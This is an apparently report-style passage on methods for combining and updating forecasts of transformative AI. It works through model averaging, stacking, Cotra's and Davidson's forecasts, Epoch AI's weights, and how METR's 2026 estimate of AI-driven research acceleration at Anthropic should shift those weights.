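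The company leaders' good record needs more careful interpretation, partly because they see models that outsiders cannot. In November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its capabilities index, against 179.4 for its strongest released model. Such knowledge helps with forecasts for the next year whatever theory a leader holds, but less with longer-range ones. Leaders also benefit when customers and investors expect rapid progress, so they might have made bold forecasts even without good evidence. Bold forecasts scored well in these 18 months because progress was fast.

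Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by late 2026. They were less accurate about revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. A forecaster who expected test scores to rise too slowly may therefore still forecast economic growth well. However, Yudkowsky also expects ordinary growth before a sudden takeoff, so the growth seen so far is weak evidence for choosing between the frameworks.

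### How far short-range accuracy carries over

The 2022 tournament tested whether accurate forecasters agree about the distant future. Its organisers divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and the best short-range forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the worst.

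This means that a reader cannot settle the dispute by asking what the most accurate forecasters believe. Short-range skill may still be useful over longer periods, but nobody yet knows which long-range estimates are right. When more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, researchers will at least be able to check whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight.

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unknown how quickly their accuracy declines on other kinds of question, including conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasts of transformative AI are often conditional too. They estimate what would follow if AI could do all research, a condition that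 has not yet been met in any scored question.

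## Combining frameworks by weighted averaging

The tests against past data and past forecasts do not eliminate any of the three frameworks or give one a decisive lead. A reader who needs a single probability can still take a weighted average of the frameworks' forecasts, though most of the difficulty is in choosing the weights.

### Bayesian model averaging

The standard statistical method, Bayesian model averaging, treats a weight as the probability that a model is true:

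P(event) = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + w₃ × p₃ + …

Here p₁ is the probability that the first model gives to the event, and w₁ is that model's weight. The weights add up to 1, and each comes from Bayes' rule:

weight = (prior probability × likelihood) ÷ (sum of the same product over all the models)

Suppose three models give probabilities of 10%, 30% and 80% for transformative AI before 2040, and their weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The weighted average is 0.5 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.3 × 80% = 35%.

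The method assumes that one of the listed models is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) explain in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that if none is true, almost all the weight goes to the least wrong model as data accumulate, even if that model is far from the truth.

For example, suppose that exactly half of new AI systems beat the previous record on some test. One model gives each new system a 20% chance of doing so, another gives it 70%, and the two models start with equal weights.

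| Systems observed | Weight on the 70% model | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% |
| 10 | 80% | 60% |
| 100 | 99.9999% | 70% |

The average starts near the right answer and gets worse as evidence arrives, because the formula shifts weight to the 70% model as if it were true, when it is only closer to the truth than its rival.

Yao and colleagues also warn that the weights depend heavily on how wide a range of parameter values each model allows before it is fitted to data. If a parameter turns out to lie between −1 and 1, widening its initial typical range from 10 to 1,000 hardly affects the fitted model but cuts the model's weight about a hundredfold. A forecaster who admits to great uncertainty about a parameter, such as the returns to software research, can therefore receive less weight than one who guessed a narrow range.

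### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate, and does not assume that any model is true:

1. Leave out one observation and fit each model to the rest.
2. Record the probability that each model gives to the missing observation.
3. Repeat this for every observation.
4. Choose the weights, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, that give the combined forecast the best average logarithmic score.

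In the example, stacking gives a weight of 0.4 to the 20% model and 0.6 to the 70% model, which produces the correct 50%. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking based on simulations and real data. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that, with enough data, stacking is also the right choice by Bayesian standards if a true model exists but is missing from the list of models. The proof does not cover cases where nobody could write down a true model, and transformative AI may be one.

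Yao and colleagues would prefer to build one larger model that contains the rivals as special cases. Economists and intelligence-centred forecasters can already do this for software research, since they use the same equation with different values for the returns. Nobody has a similar equation that also covers evolutionary ecology.

A more basic problem is that stacking needs outcomes to score, and transformative AI has not happened. A forecaster could stack models of METR's time horizons, but the weights would reflect accuracy over months rather than decades. The frameworks also forecast different quantities, so they share few outcomes that could be scored. Forecasters of transformative AI have therefore set weights mainly by judgement.

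### Averaging probabilities, odds and dates

An alternative to the plain average is to average the log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and convert the result back to a probability. For 10%, 30% and 80%, the log odds are −2.20, −0.85 and 1.39. Their weighted average is −0.85, or about 30%.

| Models' forecasts | Weights | Plain average | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 80% | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 35% | 30% |
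| 10%, 30%, 80% | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 49% | 47% |
| 0.1%, 30%, 80% | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 30% | 4% |

Moving 0.2 of the weight from the 10% model to the 80% model raises the weighted arithmetic mean by 0.2 × (80 − 10) = 14 percentage points. Readers can use the same calculation to see how much a disagreement about weights changes the combined forecast.

The last row shows the main danger of averaging log odds. If the first model's probability of transformative AI by 2040 drops to nearly zero, it almost determines the average by itself. That makes sense if the low probability is based on real knowledge, but not if it results from a simplification in the model.

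In a 2023 review of AI forecasts, Epoch AI took a plain average of the models' forecasts but averaged people's overall judgements in log odds. It reasoned that a model's forecast holds only if the model's assumptions are true, and that a plain average is the correct way to combine such conditional forecasts. People who give an overall judgement, it reasoned, have already allowed for being wrong.

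Averaging dates is riskier than averaging probabilities. Suppose the three models spread their probabilities over six decades like this:

| Forecast | 2030s | 2040s | 2050s | 2060s | 2070s | 2080s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% model (weight 0.5) | 10% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| 30% model (weight 0.2) | 30% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% model (weight 0.3) | 80% | 12% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
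| Weighted average | 35% | 10% | 9% | 14% | 20% | 12% |

The combined forecast has two peaks, in the 2030s and the 2070s. Its average date is about 2056 and its median is about 2055, and both fall in the least likely of the six decades. Forecasters who combine models should therefore publish the whole distribution.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known weighted forecast of transformative AI is now mainly of historical interest. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, then when someone could afford that much. Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra weighted six guesses based on biology and added a seventh possibility, that all six were too low:

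| Computing needed to train the model | Weight |
|---|---|
| About what a human brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Enough for a brain-sized network to learn tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Enough to train a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Enough for a brain-sized network to learn tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Enough for a brain-sized network to learn tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
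| About what all animal brains did during evolution | 10% |
| More than any of these | 10% |

Cotra set the weights partly by estimating the probability that a given amount of computing or less would be enough for transformative AI. This probability was 90% for the evolution estimate and 80% for the estimate based on tasks lasting months or years, so the evolution estimate got the 10% difference as its weight. Cotra also lowered the weight on the smallest estimates, because companies would probably have built transformative AI already if it needed so little computing.

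The resulting median was around 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that the weights people argued about hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancelled out. Using only the guess about tasks lasting hours or days would have given almost the same date.

The large error was in an input that every guess shared. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but later data put the gain at about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, Cotra's forecast had effective computing growing 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. If AI needed a trillion times more effective computing than it had in 2020, reaching that level would take about 22 years at the forecast rate and 12 at the actual one.

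Astral Codex Ten leaves open whether averaging the guesses worked as intended or was lucky. Averaging can only cancel errors that point in different directions, and all six of Cotra's biological guesses used the same forecast of algorithmic progress, so an error in that forecast would push all six in the same direction.

### Davidson's priors and Epoch AI's weights

Davidson took a very different approach in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He based his forecast only on how much effort has gone into AI since 1956 and the fact that nobody has yet built AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Under a rule devised by Laplace, the chance of success on the next try after N failures is 1 ÷ (N + 2). After 64 years of failure, that gives 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036.

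Laplace's rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the very first year, which is absurd. Davidson replaced that figure with 1 in 300, based on how often ambitious research projects succeed. The chance for the next year then becomes 1 ÷ (300 + 64), and the chance by 2036 falls to about 4%. Measuring effort in researchers' time instead of calendar years gives 8%, and measuring it in computing power gives 15%.

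Davidson gave each of the three ways of counting an initial weight of 30% and gave 10% to the possibility that such AI can never exist. After adjusting these weights for the failures so far, the result was an 8% chance of such AI by 2036. Other plausible inputs gave chances from 1 to 18%. Davidson acknowledged that the weights came from intuition.

Epoch AI's review put both forecasts into a larger average. Eight staff members weighted five models by how likely they thought each one's assumptions and method were to be essentially right:

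| Model | Average weight | Range of weights | Chance by 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 | 47% | 2052 |
| Davidson's priors | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 | 11% | After 2100 |
| Next growth mode, based on Hanson | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 | 8% | After 2100 |
| Rate of major AI discoveries | 0.03 | 0–0.15 | 8% | After 3000 |
| Emulating a human brain | 0.03 | 0–0.07 | 25% | 2064 |
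| Weighted average | | | 27% | 2089 |

The combined median of 2089 is decades away from the median of every model in the table. The models also define the event differently, so the average does not describe a single event. The published 27% is slightly below the 29% calculated from the rounded figures because Epoch AI first fitted a smooth curve to each forecast.

For 2050, at least, the result depends more on the weights than on the averaging rule, although Epoch AI warned that it depended on both, and more on the rule. Averaging log odds lowers the result from 29% to 24%, whereas applying each of the eight staff members' weights to the same five forecasts gives results from 16% to about 40%.

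### What has replaced these averages

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated when AI could replace human programmers by taking a weighted average of forecasts based on trends in coding uplift, revenue and time horizons. Each forecaster chose their own weights. They gave uplift the most weight because they had a clearer idea of how much uplift such AI would produce than of what its revenue or time horizon would be.

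In November the forecasters compared several simple extrapolations with their main model, keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress. The main model then gave a median of February 2027 for AI that can replace a company's human researchers, and most of the extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters based their final dates on their own judgement of these results.

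These newer averages use far more data about AI than Cotra and Davidson had. But they cover a narrower range of views, since nearly all the methods assume that current trends lead fairly directly to AI that automates research. Despite its faults, Epoch AI's average gave substantial weight to models that don't make this assumption.

### Models that share assumptions

An average can count the same idea more than once. Suppose one growth model gives 10% and one intelligence-centred model gives 80%, so equal weights produce 45%. If somebody publishes two more versions of the intelligence-centred model that also give 80%, equal weights produce (10 + 3 × 80) ÷ 4 = 62.5%. The forecast rises by 17.5 points although the new versions add almost no information.

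The simplest remedy is to divide the weight between frameworks first and then between the models within each one. The three intelligence-centred models would share a weight of 0.5, and the average would stay at 45%. Stacking avoids the problem for exact copies, because a copy adds nothing to the accuracy of the combined forecast.

Shared assumptions also limit how much averaging can reduce error. If n models have equal weights, typical errors of s and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the typical error of the average is

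s × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n)

When three models are each typically wrong by 10 years, their average is typically wrong by 5.8 years if their errors are independent, but by 9.3 years if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, the average of ten such models would still typically be wrong by 9.1 years.

This is why agreement between methods can mislead. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August because uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. Yet even his model-based forecast that month, the most aggressive of the three forecasters', gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they inferred from METR's report in November. The frameworks have made too few comparable forecasts for anyone to measure their correlation, but a reader can list each model's inputs and check which ones the models share.

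Including people's judgements in an average can also count the same evidence twice. Epoch AI's review included Cotra's model in one average and Cotra's personal forecast, derived from that model, in another. Keeping them separate was sensible, because combining them would have double-counted the biological anchors.

### A framework that gives no date

Epoch AI excluded Roodman's model of world output from its average because the model included no explicit forecast of transformative AI. Excluding a model gives it a weight of zero, even if the reader finds it convincing.

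Evolutionary ecology poses the same problem, since it mostly predicts which systems will spread and rarely when. Suppose a reader gives it a weight of 0.2 and reduces the other three weights to 0.4, 0.16 and 0.24. If ecology has no bearing on the date, the reader should drop it from this question and scale the other weights back up, which gives 35% again. Treating the missing forecast as 0% would wrongly lower the answer to 28%.

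Ecology can still help forecast what happens after transformative AI arrives. If the chance of transformative AI before 2040 is 35%, and ecological reasoning gives a 20% chance that people would then lose control of which systems reproduce, the chance of both is 0.35 × 0.2 = 7%. If the second figure depends on how AI arrives, such as whether one system pulls far ahead, a forecaster would need to do this multiplication separately for each model and then average the results.

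### The chance that every model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

They imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the true probability is just over one in a million, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a mistake.

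The correction matters most for extreme forecasts. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is badly wrong, and would give transformative AI before 2040 a 20% chance if it is. A forecast of 0.1% rises to 2.1%, about twenty times as high, while a forecast of 35% only falls to 33.5%.

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by asking separately whether its theory is adequate, whether the model built from that theory is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. If a reader assigns these probabilities of 80%, 70% and 95%, the argument has only a 53% chance of being sound. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found calculation errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

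A second argument helps only if it can fail independently of the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of failing have a 1% chance of both failing. If a theory they share accounts for 8 percentage points of each argument's 10%, the chance that both fail is still just over 8%.

A weighted average also needs a forecast for the case where every model is wrong. Cotra gave this case a 10% weight and assumed that transformative AI would then not arrive this century, which could only make the forecast later. But unforeseen developments can also bring AI sooner. Yudkowsky had argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Astral Codex Ten notes that no such method has appeared, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI earlier than Cotra did.

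Forecasters still tend to make this correction only toward later dates. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project lowered the model's chance of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by 2035. Assuming a 20% chance that the model is wrong, and chances of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035 if it is, gives roughly the same results. Lifland also moved dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, and had done the same with an earlier model, changing its median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030. In August Lifland thought 2030 looked more accurate than December 2028, but by November expected AI even more capable than a superhuman coder in 2027.

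A crude forecast such as Davidson's is a better fallback than zero because it needs no detailed theory of how AI will develop. It is still a model, and its estimate for 2036 ranges from 1 to 18% depending on the judgements that go into it.

### Arguments against averaging

If one model is right, averaging makes its forecast worse. The table gives the logarithmic penalties (lower is better) for the three models and for their plain average:

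| Forecast | AI arrives before 2040 | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Plain average, 35% | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| One model chosen at random, using the weights | 1.46 | 0.61 |

When forecasts disagree, their average always does better than the worst of them and worse than the best. Whatever happens, it also beats the expected result of choosing one model at random. A reader who can tell which model is right should use that model alone, but the record so far gives little reason to be confident about which one that is.

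Another objection is that the weights may just express the forecaster's prejudices. Someone who already expects AI soon can give the most weight to models that predict it, and the arithmetic then makes the conclusion look more objective than it is. The AI Futures Project's forecasters tried to avoid this by not looking at the results while they chose their inputs, although Lifland had already seen a simplified model's results. Choosing a single model also expresses a judgement, since it gives that model a weight of 1 and every other model a weight of 0. If the weights are published, critics can at least substitute their own, as the range among Epoch AI's staff shows.

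An average can also be a poor guide to action. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and think a clear account of why experts disagree is more useful than a consensus. In the example with two peaks, a government that planned for the median date of 2055 would be twenty years late if the 80% model were right. But a government that plans for several scenarios still needs weights, because it must decide how much of a limited budget to spend on each. A 35% chance of transformative AI in the 2030s would justify a good deal of early preparation, even though later dates are more likely.

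## Changing the weights when new evidence arrives

A reader should change the frameworks' weights when evidence arrives that supporters of one framework expected more than supporters of another did. METR may have published such evidence in November 2026, when it estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its AI models and how much of that speed was due to AI. Within a week, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts to 2027, while other forecasters argued that the estimate justified a much smaller change.

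### What METR measured at Anthropic

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They reached their estimate roughly as follows:

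1. They measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. They compared the rate of improvement before and after October 2025. A chart reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) shows it rising from about 15 points a year to about 29, or 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
3. They repeated the calculation with other assumptions, for example about how hard each test is. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.
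4. They looked for causes other than AI, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.
5. They guessed that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025.

METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was only 1.4 times. METR suggested that the tests may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to such tests.

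The table shows how much AI itself would be speeding up progress. For example, a total of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72.

| Total pace, compared with before | Pace due to AI, if it caused 80% of the increase | If it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's index) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

The AI Futures Project used a speed-up of 1.7. But the range that METR considers plausible also includes values that would have surprised few people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

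Outsiders cannot check the most important steps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for ruling out training compute. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. But METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not settle the matter.

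Anthropic also had an interest in the result. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, and its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

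### Other explanations of the acceleration

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a forum comment thread that has since taken up METR's findings, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024. People usually attributed that speedup to reinforcement learning for reasoning, and nobody credited AI coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. If so, each company sped up once, and the leading edge of AI has not doubled its pace twice.

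The lower figure for all developers fits this explanation. Kaplan's figures count somewhat against it, since they suggest that Anthropic was already benefiting from such training in February 2025. But Anthropic may have expanded this training long after first using it.

Alternatively, one unusually good model may account for part of the change. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) had an AI redraw METR's graph and found that the data also fit well with a one-off jump at Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. A jump alone did not fit well, because Anthropic's unreleased models kept improving quickly afterwards. If AI caused 80% of the increase in the growth rate, AI alone would have multiplied the rate by 1.5.

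Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that Anthropic may have had more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth only in the computing used for training. Companies have spent far more of their research computing on experiments than on final training runs, so extra computing for experiments could have had a large effect. If it did, AI's share of the acceleration is smaller than 80%.

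### How the AI Futures Project filtered its model

Before METR's assessment, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the project's forecasters, gave only a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. His version of the AI Futures Model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its range of parameter values but discarded the simulated histories that did not match METR's result.

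An invented example shows how filtering works. Suppose that a model produces 1,000 histories of three kinds:

| Kind of history | Number | Speed-up due to AI, May 2026 | Speed-up due to AI, November 2026 | AI can replace researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 960 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2030 |
| Steady | 15 | 1.2 | 1.7 | Late 2027 |
| Sudden | 25 | 1.05 | 1.7 | Early 2027 |

Without filtering, the median date is 2030. A forecaster who keeps only the histories with a speed-up of 1.7 in November has 40 left. Since 25 of these are sudden, the median moves to early 2027. If the forecaster also requires a speed-up of 1.2 in May, only the 15 steady histories remain, and the median moves to late 2027.

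A second measurement can therefore delay the forecast even though it confirms that AI was already helping. In the steady histories, the extra speed grows from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, a factor of 3.5. In the sudden ones, it grows from 0.05 to 0.7, a factor of 14, and would soon be enormous if growth continued at that rate. Lifland and colleagues found the same effect in their model. Filtering on November alone gave a median of February 2027, but adding an estimate of 1.2 for May made the forecast later because it implied slower growth than in most of the remaining histories.

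Filtering is ordinary Bayesian updating on the parameters if the model's structure is right, but it can produce a confident forecast from a few unusual simulations. In the example, the late-2027 date rests on 1.5% of the simulations, and the modeller probably gave little thought to whether those were realistic. Most of the project's simpler extrapolations gave dates later than February. For example, extending a chart of how many research tasks Anthropic has automated gave late 2027.

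### Repairing the parameters or doubting the model

The fraction of histories that survive a filter is roughly the model's likelihood for the new observation. In the example, the November filter keeps 4% of the histories. Filtering makes the forecast earlier, but the 4% figure is also a reason to check whether a different model predicted the observation better. A forecaster who only filters adjusts the model's parameters without making that comparison.

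Changing a parameter is enough if some value within its plausible range explains the surprise and still fits the older data. Otherwise the model's structure needs to change. For example, if a model attributes an acceleration to AI when it really came from more computing power for experiments, no value for the rate of AI progress would correct the error. Lifland and colleagues considered both kinds of correction, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusion about why the model had been wrong.

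A repaired model should also fit evidence that its builders did not use to repair it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be speeding up researchers if it has roughly doubled overall progress:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If the growth of training compute has not changed, algorithms must supply all the extra progress. They would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before if training compute used to supply a third of the progress, and 3 times as fast if it supplied half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's share.
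2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments have not sped up, labour must rise by the square of this factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary factor might be about 10.

Cotra notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the speed-up of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. With the figure of 1.4 for all developers, the first two steps give a factor of only about 2.6 to 3.2. The 12 comes from informal polls, which METR gave little weight because staff had answered without much thought, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

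People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In early 2025 an experiment by METR found that programmers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. A year later, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more in at least two answers. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

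Even a twelvefold speed-up would not prove that AI research has become self-sustaining. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up in April, so a twelvefold one in October would be a threefold rise. At 29 points a year, the index would have risen by about 14.5 points in those six months, so the speed-up would have grown by about 8% per point. Cunningham and his co-authors calculate that the loop needs about 15% per point to sustain itself, or 7% using the highest published estimate of software progress.

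The repaired model makes a prediction that can be tested soon. If the extra speed due to AI grew from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November and grows by the same factor again by May 2027, progress will then be about 3.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. If Anthropic's acceleration was a one-off change, like the one Epoch AI's comparison of curves detected in 2024, the pace will stay roughly where it is.

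### Updating the weights of two frameworks

Now suppose that a reader gives growth economics a weight of 70% and intelligence-centred models 30%. The reader judges that METR's result had a probability of 2% under the first framework and 20% under the second. Multiplying each weight by its likelihood gives

growth economics: 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014

intelligence-centred models: 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.060

The new weight on intelligence-centred models is 0.060 ÷ (0.014 + 0.060), or 81%.

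This calculation assumes that METR's result reliably reflects what is happening in AI research. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance the measurement is uninformative, for example because Anthropic tuned its models to the tests. Suppose also that an uninformative measurement would come out this high 10% of the time whichever framework is right. The likelihoods become 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6% and 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. The new weight is 0.045 ÷ (0.042 + 0.045), or 52%.

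| Chance that the measurement is uninformative | Likelihood, growth economics | Likelihood, intelligence-centred | New weight on intelligence-centred models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 20% | 81% |
| 25% | 4% | 17.5% | 65% |
| 50% | 6% | 15% | 52% |
| 75% | 8% | 12.5% | 40% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Doubt about the measurement helps growth economics most, because it offers another explanation for a result that framework made very unlikely. Future measurements may also be more likely to be uninformative. Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on many of the company's tests, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that AI capabilities are getting harder to measure.

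The AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast put the probability of such a speed-up below 4%, so 20% is generous to intelligence-centred models. If the right likelihoods were 4% and 2%, the weight on those models would rise only from 30% to 46%. With 4% and 0.4% it would again reach 81%, because only the ratio of the likelihoods matters. Growth economists did not publish a probability for this event, and anyone who supplies one now already knows the outcome, so it is safer to try several values than to rely on one.

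Readers should also avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 with its Claude Opus 5.5 model. METR's figure relies on Anthropic's data, so anyone who already updated on the earlier estimate should update less on METR's. Other people's new forecasts add even less. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Paul Christiano and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, among others, set out their expectations after the assessment appeared. If METR's result changed their minds, their agreement is not separate evidence.

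METR's result also bears on only part of the path to transformative AI. Tadepalli notes that many people with later forecasts accept that AI may automate AI research, but doubt that this will quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts at everything, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. Suppose a reader raises their probability of automated AI research by the end of 2027 from 20% to 60%, but still thinks that, if it happens, there is a 30% chance of AI matching top experts at all white-collar work by then. Their probability of both rises from 6% to 18%. To reach the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65%, the reader would also need to think the last step is easy, and METR did not study that step.

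### What the economic data add

The American economy shows no comparable acceleration. When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updated its indicators in July 2026, output and productivity were still growing at their usual rates. Todd's review likewise found that forecasters had mostly been right to expect little effect on total output and employment by late 2026. Many things besides AI affect productivity, so AI may still have had some effect even though growth was ordinary.

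Most growth economists would have expected this. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast growth of only 3.3% a year for 2025 to 2029. Intelligence-centred forecasters disagree with one another. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until a sudden takeoff, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to transform AI research before the rest of the economy. But a forecaster who thought capable AI agents would raise output at once should be surprised.

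Ordinary productivity growth is strong evidence against some intelligence-centred models and almost none against others. Suppose the reader with 52% on intelligence-centred models and 48% on growth economics thinks ordinary growth had a 90% chance under growth economics. If the intelligence-centred models predict that AI will change research first, so that ordinary growth had an 80% chance under them, their weight falls only to 49%. If they predict quick effects on the whole economy, so that ordinary growth had a 5% chance, their weight falls to about 6%.

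Evolutionary ecology makes no clear prediction about total output, so ordinary productivity growth should hardly change its weight. The scores of individual companies are more relevant. By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI led for a while after its acceleration, then Anthropic caught up and took the lead. This fits Hendrycks's expectation that several developers would stay close in ability better than it fits the prediction that one system would pull permanently ahead.

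Bottlenecks can explain most of the gap between fast progress at Anthropic and ordinary growth in productivity. The bottleneck formula implies that even infinitely productive software would raise American output by only about 2%. Over four years, that would add about half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to notice among the usual fluctuations. This is a real explanation because the formula gives the size of the effect without being adjusted to fit the 2026 data. The explanation holds only while AI's gains stay within a small part of the economy. If AI were already doing a large share of office work much more cheaply, the same formula would predict a rise in output too large to miss.

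Lags are easier to misuse, because a forecaster who never specifies the length of the lag can explain any number of years of ordinary growth. Some lag is plausible, since factories took decades to gain much from electricity and companies may likewise need years to reorganise around AI. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to raise productivity visibly after an average of five years, with a 20% chance each year that the rise begins. Each year of ordinary growth then has a likelihood of 80%. The table compares such forecasts with a rival that expects ordinary growth every year, starting from equal weights.

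| Average lag | Likelihood of each ordinary year | Weight after 5 ordinary years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 80% | 25% |
| 20 years | 95% | 44% |
| Not specified | 100% | 50% |

If a forecaster attributes ordinary growth to slow adoption without saying how long the lag will last, the lag is an excuse, because the forecast loses no weight however long growth stays ordinary. A forecaster can also make the claim testable by predicting where the gains will appear first. If slow adoption is the reason, the companies that reorganised earliest around AI should already be more productive than similar companies that did not. If they are not, the missing growth will not appear when the others catch up.
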